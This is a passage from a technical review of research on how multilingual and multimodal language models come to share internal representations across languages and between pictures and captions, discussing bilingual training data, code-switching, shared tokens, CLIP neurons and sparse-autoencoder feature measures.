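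| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

The word scores are more relevant to a feature for bridges. At layer 12, about halfway through the model, removing the bilingual documents lowered the score by 13.6 percentage points, so text that contains both languages helps connect individual words. But the model trained without them still found the right word 55.1% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a random guess among 2,000 words. Most of the connection seems not to depend on the words appearing in the same document. It seems less likely that the filter missed enough bilingual text to teach the model thousands of word pairs, though nobody has measured how much it missed.

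Sentence retrieval hardly changed, but it is an easier test. A sentence contains many clues, and its representation only has to be closer to its translation than to 2,999 other sentences, so mistakes about individual words may not matter. The test sentences also come from WMT, a translation benchmark built largely from news, which often contains names and numbers that stay the same in translation. Scores below 2% at layer 0 suggest that matching tokens alone are not enough to find the translation, but later layers could learn to give names and numbers more weight.

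The researchers reported retrieval only for models trained on all the bilingual documents or none, so it is unclear whether restoring the parallel documents alone would repair word retrieval as it did translation.

Shao and colleagues also point to other tests on which removing bilingual documents made little difference. Two of them present a passage in one language and a question about it in another. The average score fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 on the other, which suggests that the languages remain connected. The reasoning tests are weaker evidence because they generally give each question in a single language, so a model whose German and English were entirely separate could do just as well. Some of the scores are also close to what guessing would give. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the models scored between 48% and 56%, and guessing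 gives about 50%.

### Varying the amount of parallel text

A second experiment reached a similar result with Finnish, which is unrelated to English and has a very different grammar. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about four-fifths of them English. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of each model's training text. Many of the pairs were written as an instruction to translate a sentence, followed by the answer. They kept the English, Finnish and parallel texts in separate chunks so that no chunk mixed unrelated English and Finnish documents.

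They compared the finished models in five ways.

| Measure | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | whether English and Finnish sentences overlap along the two directions in which representations vary most | they overlap in the middle layers of all four models |
| Cosine similarity | how closely the representations of a sentence and its translation point in the same direction | translations are closer than random pairs in all four models |
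| PWCCA, a form of correlation analysis | how well English representations correlate with Finnish ones after the best linear match | the peak is about 0.7 in all four models |
| Language-specific neurons | how many neurons reveal which language the text is in | slightly fewer with parallel text |
| Control vectors | whether adding a "Finnish" direction makes the model continue an English story in sensible Finnish | it works about equally well in all four models |

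Removing parallel text made only a small difference to the neurons. Of the 132,096 neurons in each model, 4,666 were good indicators of Finnish in the model trained without parallel text, compared with 4,485 to 4,538 in the other models. About 51,000 neurons in every model hardly distinguished the languages.

Parallel text may have mattered more early in training. Over the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with 5% parallel text lost the least coherence when the control vector switched it to Finnish, and the model with none lost the most. This difference later disappeared. Each amount of parallel text was tested in only one training run, so small differences like these may be due to chance.

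The cosine result needs a caveat, because Leino and Tiedemann found a clear gap between translations and random pairs even in an untrained model. That model's weights were random, so it had no concepts that could explain the gap. The researchers suggest that the gap comes from tokens that appear in both languages, such as names.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a sentence and its translation have ten tokens each, and three of them are the same: a name, a year and the full stop. An untrained model gives each token a random list of numbers. Long random lists are nearly at right angles to each other, so their cosine is close to 0, while the cosine of a list with itself is 1. If each list has length 1 and the sentence's representation is the average of its tokens, then the cosine between the two sentences is about

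$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10}} = 0.3$$

An unrelated Finnish sentence that shares only the full stop would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the English one. The translation looks three times as similar, although the model has learned nothing about either language. A common cue produces this difference, and any study that reports only the cosine similarity of translations may be measuring that cue.

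The correlation measure better distinguishes the trained models from the untrained one, which scored much lower. However, it provides little evidence about individual features, because it is calculated after finding the linear transformation that best matches the English representations with the Finnish ones. If the model used one direction for "bridge" and another for "silta", the Finnish word, the transformation could map one to the other and the correlation would still be high, even though a sparse autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each word.

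### Translations in separate documents

Neither experiment shows what happens when a model is trained without any translations. To keep the subject matter the same for all four models, Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of each model's training text, or 10 billion tokens, from their translation datasets. For the model without parallel text, they must have included this material as ordinary English and Finnish. They do not explicitly say that they included both halves of each pair. But the datasets contain only about 4.5 billion tokens, so they had to use much of the material more than once, and most sentences probably appeared in both languages. The experiment therefore seems to compare training on adjacent translations with training on translations scattered through the text.

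The filtered web text of Shao and colleagues has the same limitation. If a company publishes English and German versions of a page at separate addresses, neither page is bilingual, so both remain. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which both FineWeb collections come, contains a great many such pages. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019), in *CCMatrix*, searched 32.7 billion sentences from the archive in 38 languages and found 4.5 billion parallel sentences. El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019), in *CCAligned*, found over 392 million pairs of web pages that were translations of each other or had comparable content. Machine translation produces more of these pages, and *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) uses the presence of a sentence in many languages as a sign of it.

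Translations in separate documents can give two languages matching patterns. If "bridge" appears near "river" on an English page, "Brücke" will appear near "Fluss" in the German version. But a model cannot learn from these pages the way it can from a phrasebook. In both experiments, the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so an English page could not help them predict its German version elsewhere in the data. The distributional hypothesis describes learning from matching patterns, which is compatible with a shared concept but not with the idea that a feature merely links two words that appeared together.

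Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, directly tested whether the placement of translations in the training data matters. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text and added material from Indonesian-English and Chinese-English translation datasets. One model got only the Indonesian and Chinese sentences from these datasets. Another also got their English translations, shuffled so that each foreign sentence was followed by an unrelated English one. A third got each sentence next to its translation. The table gives the models' BLEU scores when the prompts contained no worked examples.

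| Training material | Indonesian to English | Chinese to English | English to Indonesian | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sentences only | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Both languages, shuffled apart | 14.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Both languages, side by side | 27.5 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 12.1 |

Scattered translations more than doubled the score for translating Indonesian into English, but they did not help translation from English. With five worked examples in the prompt, they lowered the score for translating Chinese into English. The researchers ran each experiment only once. They measured only translation and reasoning, so the results do not show how similar the models' internal representations were.

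Qorib and colleagues also examined which words were translated correctly by models trained without the added parallel data. The models translated a word more accurately if it had appeared within 2,048 tokens of its translation somewhere in the training text, even compared with words of similar frequency. This supports the finding that bilingual documents help mainly with individual words.

An older experiment did look at representations and found a large effect of matching content. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, used a tiny version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They copied a simplified English New Testament into "Fake-English" by giving every token a new identity, so the copy kept the original's grammar and meaning but shared no words with it.

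When the model read the whole text in both English and Fake-English, sentence retrieval at layer 8 was 97% and word retrieval was 79%. In another run, the model read one half of the text in English and the other half in Fake-English, so no sentence appeared in both. Sentence retrieval fell to 50% and word retrieval to 15%. The text is only 228,000 words long, so its halves may have had too little in common. The model also learned the split text less well. Billions of web pages in two languages overlap far more in their subjects, even if none is a translation of another.

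Dufter and Schütze also found that matching content can fail to produce shared representations. When they reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence, both retrieval scores fell to 1% or less, although each sentence still had an exact counterpart. They suspect this is related to how BERT encodes word position. The result also shows that the model was not simply matching the two vocabularies by word frequency, because reversing the order leaves frequencies unchanged.

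### Shared tokens

Removing mixed-language documents also leaves in place the tokens that languages share. English, French, German, Spanish and Finnish all use the Latin alphabet and have many tokens in common, including names, numbers and related words such as "nation". The model starts with the same embedding for such a token in every language, which may help it learn how the rest of the languages correspond.

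One early experiment suggested that tokens shared between languages hardly matter. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-style models on Wikipedia in English and either French, Russian or Chinese. In one version they marked every word with its language, so that even "Paris" became two unrelated tokens. They then trained each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language. Accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower on average than with shared tokens. Giving each language its own copy of the first six of the eight layers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points.

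More recently, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained small models, with 85 million parameters, to predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They used the same kind of test, in which guessing would be right a third of the time. The table compares models that shared all the usual tokens with models that shared none.

| Language paired with English | Accuracy with shared tokens | Accuracy without shared tokens |
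|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, the models transferred almost nothing they had learned in English, although their training text came from CCMatrix, a collection of translations. The researchers had shuffled the sentences, so scattered translations were evidently not enough for transfer at this scale. Tokens with the same meaning were still slightly more similar inside the model than tokens with different meanings. The two experiments differ in model type, size and training, and nobody has established which difference matters. Kallini and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change their result.

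Their experiment also shows how spelling can produce a false match. "Pie" means a dessert in English and "foot" in Spanish. In one version, the two languages shared only tokens whose meanings differ in this way, and each language had separate tokens for those with matching meanings. When English was paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the models represented tokens with different meanings as more similar across languages than tokens with the same meaning. A feature that fires on the same string in two languages may be responding to the spelling rather than the meaning, even in the middle layers, where the researchers measured similarity.

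Removing mixed-language documents could affect languages in non-Latin scripts differently. Kallini and colleagues report that when English shares a token with Chinese or Arabic and the meaning is the same in both, the token is often an English word inside Chinese or Arabic text. A filter that removes mixed-language documents would therefore remove many of these shared tokens. It leaves most of the tokens that English and French share, because each language uses them in its own text. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only major languages in the Latin script. Their result may make the connection between English and Chinese look more robust than it is.

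A stricter test is to train a separate model on each language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) finds that researchers can align the representations of even these models.

### From whole representations to single features

None of these experiments used a sparse autoencoder, so they do not show what happens to individual features. Retrieval precision can be high even when feature overlap is low. A translation can be the nearest of 3,000 sentences if only a tenth of its features also fire on the original, provided that the other sentences share fewer. The high retrieval scores are compatible with the modest overlaps that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average can also hide differences between concepts. Without bilingual documents, "bridge" and "pont" might still share a feature while a rarer pair of words no longer does.

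Shao and colleagues have released their models and filtered text, so researchers could fit one dictionary to the model trained with bilingual documents and another to the model trained without them, then compare which features fire in both languages. They would also need to filter the text used to train the dictionaries, because a dictionary could otherwise learn a merged feature from bilingual text that was absent from the model's training data.

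## Does adding mixed-language text create alignment, and how far does it reach?

When researchers removed bilingual documents from the training data, English stayed largely connected to other European languages. The opposite experiment tests whether adding mixed-language text creates *alignment*, meaning that a text and its translation have similar representations inside the model. It uses small models that would otherwise be trained on each language separately. For English and Chinese, the effect can be very large.

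### Swapping words and sentences

Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained models of 98 million parameters on 100 million words, a third each in English, Dutch and Chinese. They left a third of the documents in each language unchanged and had a larger language model rewrite the rest. In half of the rewritten documents, it replaced some words with words from another language, producing sentences such as "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas". In the other half, it translated about every second sentence. They trained the baseline models on the same documents in their original languages.

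In the sentence-switched documents, a Chinese sentence replaces an English one, and the model has to use it to predict the English sentence that follows. A sentence generally does not appear beside its translation. Word switching, however, can put a word next to its translation. In one published example, each Chinese word in a Dutch sentence comes directly after the Dutch word it translates.

The researchers then measured retrieval precision on 997 sentences and their translations, averaged over layers 6 to 11 of the 12-layer models. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Some models were trained first on the word-switched text, then on the sentence-switched text, and then on the unchanged documents. These models found the right translation between English and Chinese 61.4% of the time, compared with 5.5% for baseline models trained on the original documents in the same order.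 The alignment persisted through the last stage, when the models were trained only on monolingual text.

Other models, including those for four control corpora, trained on their documents in random order. Each figure below is an average over eight training runs, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 2 percentage points.

| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | Dutch–Chinese |
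|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 78.5% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Word and sentence switching | 88.8% | 65.5% | 54.5% |
| Word switching only | 85.5% | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Sentence switching only | 86.1% | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| Documents followed by their translation | 86.0% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| Word salad | 76.2% | 4.2% | 3.4% |

Whole translations helped English and Chinese only about half as much as either kind of switching, even though they reliably put both words of a pair in the same document. Using a Chinese word or sentence in place of an English one seems to work better than printing the two versions one after the other. The comparison is not exact, because a different language model wrote the full translations and the researchers discarded some documents to stay within the word budget.

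### Random foreign words

The "word salad" corpus tests whether the foreign words have to make sense in context for alignment to appear. In a third of the documents, random words from another language replace roughly 35% of the words of three or more letters. In Chinese text, the foreign words are added without removing anything. English and Chinese words therefore often appear together, but the inserted words are unrelated to the meaning of the passage. English–Chinese retrieval was 4.2%, slightly below the baseline.

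This is good evidence that a model does not align two languages merely because they appear on the same page. The model could still be relying on co-occurrence in a narrower sense, by learning that "bridge" and 桥, the Chinese word for it, belong together as a pair. Random insertion would not teach that pair, so it should fail to align the languages whether the model learns word pairs or shared concepts.

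### Words that never switched

To separate those two accounts, Rooryck and colleagues looked at words that the word switching left unchanged. Suppose the Chinese word 桥 often replaced "bridge" in English sentences, but 河 never replaced "river". A model that learned each pair separately would connect "bridge" with 桥 and leave "river" and 河 as far apart as before. If the model connected the two languages more generally, "river" and 河 should also move closer together.

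The researchers called a word *embedded* if the rewriting ever inserted it into a text in another language, and *never-embedded* if the rewriting neither inserted nor replaced it. They matched 1,102 words of each kind by part of speech, number of tokens and frequency. For each word, they averaged its representation over a set of sentences and ranked candidate words in the other language by similarity. The candidates had the same part of speech and a similar frequency, so a model could not do well just by separating nouns from verbs or common words from rare ones.

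Compared with the baseline, code-switching raised the median percentile rank of the correct translation by 0.064 for inserted words and 0.045 for never-inserted words, which would be 64 and 45 places in a list of 1,000 candidates. The never-inserted words gained about 70% as much as the inserted ones, but they would have gained nothing if the model had learned only word-by-word associations. This test is therefore more informative than the much larger jump in sentence retrieval, which thousands of separate word links might have produced.

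A significant weakness is that the definition of "never-embedded" covers only word switching, while these models also read documents in which whole sentences had changed language. For example, 河 may never have replaced "river" as a single word but could have appeared in a Chinese sentence that replaced an English one. The models trained on word switching alone would give a stricter test. A never-embedded word could also share tokens with an embedded one, as "bridges" might with "bridge".

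*PreAlign* (2024) found a similar spread in an earlier experiment. It taught a model to align translations of only the most frequent 25% of words, but the benefit extended to other words, which the model also became better at predicting.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* finds that representations in separately trained models of different languages partly match after a rotation. If a model's representations of English and Chinese also differ mainly by a rotation, mixed-language text that links some words could align the others too.

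In an invented two-dimensional example, the Chinese words have the same arrangement as the English ones, but rotated by a quarter turn.

| Word | English position | Chinese position | Chinese position after turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Bridge | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Boat | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Before rotation, the cosine between the English and Chinese words for "boat" is $0.6 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. A rotation that aligns the English words for "river" and "bridge" with their Chinese translations raises it to 1, although nothing linked the two words for "boat".

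Real training does not have to move all the words together like this, so the rotation remains a hypothesis. Rooryck and colleagues report one result that fits it. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of representations are arranged and ignores rotation. For English and Chinese sentences, CKA rose only from 0.56 without code-switching to 0.63 with it, while retrieval at the same layer rose from 7% to 68%. However, CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated data when there are only slightly more sentences than dimensions, as there were here, so the 0.56 may overstate how similar the arrangements were.

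### A cruder way of switching

A second experiment on the same kind of model got a different result for Chinese. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, trained separate English–Dutch and English–Chinese models and aimed to switch about 10% of the words. They built their dictionaries from film and television subtitles and always used the most probable translation, whatever the context. They trained four versions three times each, combining either a constant or a falling rate of switching with switches on any word or only on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

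With a constant rate and no restriction on the words, retrieval from English to Dutch rose from 13.9% to 30.5%, and the other versions also improved it. Retrieval from English to Chinese fell from 5.6% to between 2.6% and 2.8%. Chinese words became more similar to their English translations, but also to random English words, which does not help to pick out the right translation.

The researchers also examined 5,285 English–Dutch *cognates*, words with a similar form and meaning in both languages. The baseline already placed pairs with nearly identical spelling, such as "material" and "materiaal", close together. Code-switching increased the similarity of pairs with less similar spellings, such as "answer" and "antwoord". Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model connected meanings as well as spellings.

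The evidence is modest, because the correlation between similar spelling and similar representation fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 after code-switching. Spelling still accounted for about 52% of the variation (the correlation squared), down from 56%.

Several differences could explain why Chinese improved in one experiment and not in the other. Rooryck and colleagues used a language model that could choose words to suit the sentence, while Huang and colleagues used a dictionary that they describe as noisy. The dictionary substitutions seem to have damaged the Chinese text itself. On a test of Chinese grammar where guessing scores 50%, accuracy dropped from 76% to about 55%, whereas the code-switched models of Rooryck and colleagues matched or nearly matched their baseline.

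The two teams also measured different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues represented each sentence by averaging its token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers the model starts with. Rooryck and colleagues measured layers 6 to 11 and found that code-switching hardly changed the embeddings. Measuring only the embeddings could therefore miss alignment that forms later in the model. Neither team varied the dictionary or the layer alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

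### From aligned sentences to shared facts

Alignment between sentences also need not mean that a fact learned in one language is available in the other. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then fitted the model's accuracy on questions in language $A$ to the number of appearances:

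$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times a fact appears in languages $A$ and $B$, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the gains in accuracy per appearance. The transfer score is $100 \times \beta_B / \beta_A$. A score of 100% means that an appearance in the other language raises accuracy as much as one in the language of the question, and 0% means that it doesn't raise accuracy.

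A 360-million-parameter model scored 0.9% on English and Arabic, averaged over both directions. Randomly swapping words for their dictionary translations raised the score only to 2.2%. The score rose to 12.6% when the researchers replaced Arabic words with English tokens of the same meaning wherever they could, keeping the Arabic word order. It was only 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary, so, as with word salad, shared tokens helped little without shared meaning.

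Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens. The transfer score between them was −2.6%, which they treat as zero. It stayed near zero in a model with 7 billion parameters, and when both copies contained the same documents. The two sets of token embeddings had similar structures, but matching tokens did not have matching embeddings. So similar structure alone does not seem to be enough to connect two languages, at least at the embedding layer, and something has to link particular words. Sharing 20% of each embedding between matching tokens raised the score to only 8.6%, while sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%.

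Rooryck and colleagues also found that much better alignment brought little practical benefit. Under the staged order, their models' average score on the BabyLM benchmarks for small models rose from 46.36 to 46.72.

### Why larger models align without added mixed text

The baseline for English and Chinese was low, whereas Shao and colleagues found that models trained without bilingual documents still retrieved 92.5% of translated sentences. The two experiments differ in several ways at once, so the results may not conflict.

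| | Rooryck and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 98 million | 1.35 billion |
| Distinct training text | about 135 million tokens | about 120 billion tokens |
| Total tokens read | about 1.35 billion | 143 billion |
| Languages paired with English | Dutch, Chinese | French, German, Spanish |

The choice of languages probably explains much of the conflict. Without code-switching, the same small models retrieved 5.4% of English–Chinese translations and 78.5% of English–Dutch ones. Small models with little data can therefore align two Latin-alphabet languages without added mixed text. But Dutch is also closely related to English, so this comparison does not separate the effect of script from that of language family. Leino and Tiedemann found alignment between English and Finnish, which share a script but not a family. That suggests script or shared tokens may matter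 more, although their models were also trained on far more text.

Retrieval precision makes the gap look wider than it is because it counts only correct translations ranked first. By that measure, the baseline models almost always failed on English and Chinese. Yet the same models gave the correct translation a median rank of 105 out of 997, compared with 499 expected by chance. Rooryck and colleagues conclude that code-switching "sharpens" a rough alignment that already exists.

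More training data may increase alignment, but the evidence is only indirect. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models of 1 billion parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Alignment generally rose during training, especially for Arabic and Chinese, and became high in the later layers, so a different script does not permanently prevent alignment. But the models were trained on ordinary web text, which can contain bilingual documents, so longer training may also have exposed them to more translations. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train English–Chinese models on this much text after removing the bilingual documents.

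The same experiment does isolate the effect of the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Von Rad and colleagues kept the vocabulary at 64,000 tokens but changed how many languages shared it. With fewer languages, alignment in the early and middle layers was usually higher. English and German first reached 90% at layer 10 when the vocabulary covered only those two languages, and at layer 13 when it covered 419. Rooryck and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 16,384 tokens for three languages, which may have lowered their baseline, but they did not test this.

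How model size affects alignment is mostly guesswork, and the guesses conflict. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that limited capacity may make a model share representations, in which case smaller models would share more. *nmT5* (2021) found signs that larger models need parallel data less. In the experiment with two copies of English, going from 360 million to 7 billion parameters made almost no difference, but the experiment measured shared facts, and the larger model was also trained on more text.

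The studies also seem to disagree about which kind of mixed text helps. Shao and colleagues found that parallel documents restored their models' ability to translate and code-switching documents did little, whereas Rooryck and colleagues got better alignment from code-switching than from whole translations. But Shao and colleagues scored the translations their models wrote, while Rooryck and colleagues compared internal representations. The amount of code-switching also differed. Code-switching documents, broadly defined, made up only about 1.4% of Shao and colleagues' text, while Rooryck and colleagues deliberately put translated words or sentences into two-thirds of their corpus.

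## How much do image captions explain?

Translated pages mostly enter a language model's training data by accident, along with the rest of the web, but developers collect captioned pictures on purpose and train some models only to match captions to pictures. A feature that fires on both a photograph of a bridge and the word "bridge" may therefore be a direct product of the training task.

### Matching pictures with captions

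The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. In this kind of model, an *embedding* is a list that stands for a whole picture or text, not for one token. Because picture and text embeddings have the same length, CLIP can compare them directly in a *joint embedding space*.

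During training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, each scaled to length 1, so that multiplying them gives the cosine between them. The *contrastive objective* for the pictures is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j/\tau)}$$

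The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in cosine matter. A second term of the same form uses the probability of the right picture for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two. Training therefore pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions.

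The embeddings of a picture and its caption don't have to become the same, though. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The probability of the right caption is

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.67$$

With cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 the probability would be the same, because it depends only on the differences between them. In practice, pictures and texts end up in separate regions of the space, which researchers call the *modality gap*.

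The objective also rewards a correct match regardless of which cue produced it. An object, a typical background, a logo or a printed word can all help pick out the right caption, so all of them are worth encoding.

### Words inside pictures

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry.

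This neuron is in the network that processes pictures, which never receives text as tokens. The "written word" was a picture of letters. The neuron therefore links several kinds of picture, which is a narrower result than linking pictures to text.

Captions can explain why a feature fires for both a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider", even if no training picture contains both. Photographs of spiders and posters with "spider" printed on them both tend to have captions that mention spiders. Training pulls the representations of both kinds of picture towards those of similar captions, and so towards each other.

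The link also affected CLIP's answers. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Another neuron responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and dollar signs laid over a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The text alone had the same effect as the object, even when the rest of the picture plainly showed something else, as one would expect from an either-or feature.

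Test images often contain words. A postcard of the Golden Gate Bridge may have the name printed on it, and a feature could fire on the lettering even if the model hasn't recognised the bridge. Researchers can check for this by blanking out the words and by printing the name on a picture of something else.

### Features that fire on one side only

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary trained only on text, so the dictionary can't have merged separate directions for photographs and words. The model may still have learned the link between them from captions. Most other research on image-text features uses dictionaries trained on both pictures and text, and features that respond equally to both are hard to find in those dictionaries.

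Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. For each feature they calculated a *modality score*:

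$$M_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the two averages are over pictures and over texts. A feature scores 1 if it fires only on pictures, 0 if it fires only on text, and 0.5 if it fires equally on both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Features that fired almost exclusively on one modality accounted for nearly all of the total activation.

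The mix of data used to train the dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers varied it from five pictures for every text to five texts for every picture. This changed how many features of each kind the dictionary learned, but the most active features stayed much the same.

This does not yet show that these models have separate concepts for pictures and for words. The researchers also tested whether an embedding's position along each feature's direction predicts if it came from a picture or a text. For many features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, the prediction was little better than chance. These features fire only for pictures or only for text, even though their directions are almost neutral between the two.

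Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute features that fire on only one modality to the dictionary's cut-off, which keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose photographs of surfboards reach 0.30 along some direction and captions about surfboards reach 0.25. If the cut-off is 0.28, the feature will fire on the photographs but not the captions, even though the model represents the two in almost the same way. Whether a feature fires on one modality or both is therefore only weak evidence about whether the concept is shared.

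### The bridge score

If most features fire on one modality, pairs of features might do the connecting. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues devised the *bridge score*. For features $i$ and $j$ it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The first factor, *co-activation*, is the strength of feature $i$ on a picture times the strength of feature $j$ on its caption, averaged over all matched pairs. The second is the cosine between the two features' directions. Suppose feature $i$ fires at 0.4 on one picture in ten, and feature $j$ fires at 0.5 on the captions of exactly those pictures. Their co-activation is $0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. If the cosine is 0.6, the bridge score is $0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.012$.

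Two features that both represent surfboards should have a high score. But if feature $i$ responds to breaking waves, feature $j$ responds to the word "surfboard", and nearly every photograph with that word in its caption also shows waves, then $i$ and $j$ will fire together almost as often as two surfboard features would.

The second factor doesn't solve the problem, because contrastive training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its caption. Waves and the word "surfboard" may end up with similar directions because they often appear in the same pairs. Frequent pairing can raise both factors, so a high score is equally consistent with a shared concept and a learned association. The researchers found that an image feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of related descriptions, which they interpret as flexible grounding of meaning. A loose association with beach scenes could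 produce the same cluster. Distinguishing a shared concept from an association requires pictures that show surfboards and waves separately, such as a surfboard on a car roof in a city, or an empty sea.

The score also lacks a baseline. A feature that fires on every picture and another that fires on every caption will have high co-activation whatever the pictures show. Shuffling the captions among the pictures would reveal such pairs, because their co-activation would not change. In the example above, it would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. Shuffling would not separate waves from surfboards, though, because the two really do occur together.

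### Split dictionaries and a remedy

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a dictionary *modality-split* if a picture and a text never have an active feature in common. They tried to prevent splitting by changing how the dictionary learns. Their autoencoder processes a picture and its caption together, with this loss:

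$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the picture and the caption. In the last term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the picture and $w_i$ is its strength on the caption. The sum is $1+1=2$ if the picture and caption use different features at strength 1, but only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ if they use the same one. The earlier calculation with a merged feature gave the same two penalties, but there the two directions had to be active on the same token. Here the researchers supply the co-occurrence by telling the autoencoder which picture goes with which caption.

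The full version of the method also hides the same random subset of features from the picture and the caption in each pair during training, so that both must be encoded using the same remaining features. The table shows how many features fired on at least one picture and at least one text in a test set of 10,000 pairs.

| Embeddings | Features in the dictionary | Fire on both, ordinary training | Fire on both, full remedy |
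|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8,192 | 5,364 | 6,909 |
| SigLIP2 | 12,288 | 3,206 | 6,972 |
| AIMv2 | 12,288 | 2,152 | 3,910 |

Even with ordinary training, 65% of the features in the CLIP dictionary fired on both pictures and captions. The finding that most features are confined to one modality uses a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A feature that fires on 900 pictures and one caption counts toward the 65%, but if it fires equally strongly each time, its modality score is 0.999.

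The researchers also tested whether the features alone could classify pictures, by comparing each picture's features with those of the category names. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy rose from 65.7% with an ordinary dictionary to 84.2% with the full remedy, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's complete embeddings. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it rose from 30.3% to 37.3%, far below CLIP's 68.6%. The remedy makes the features more useful for connecting pictures with words.

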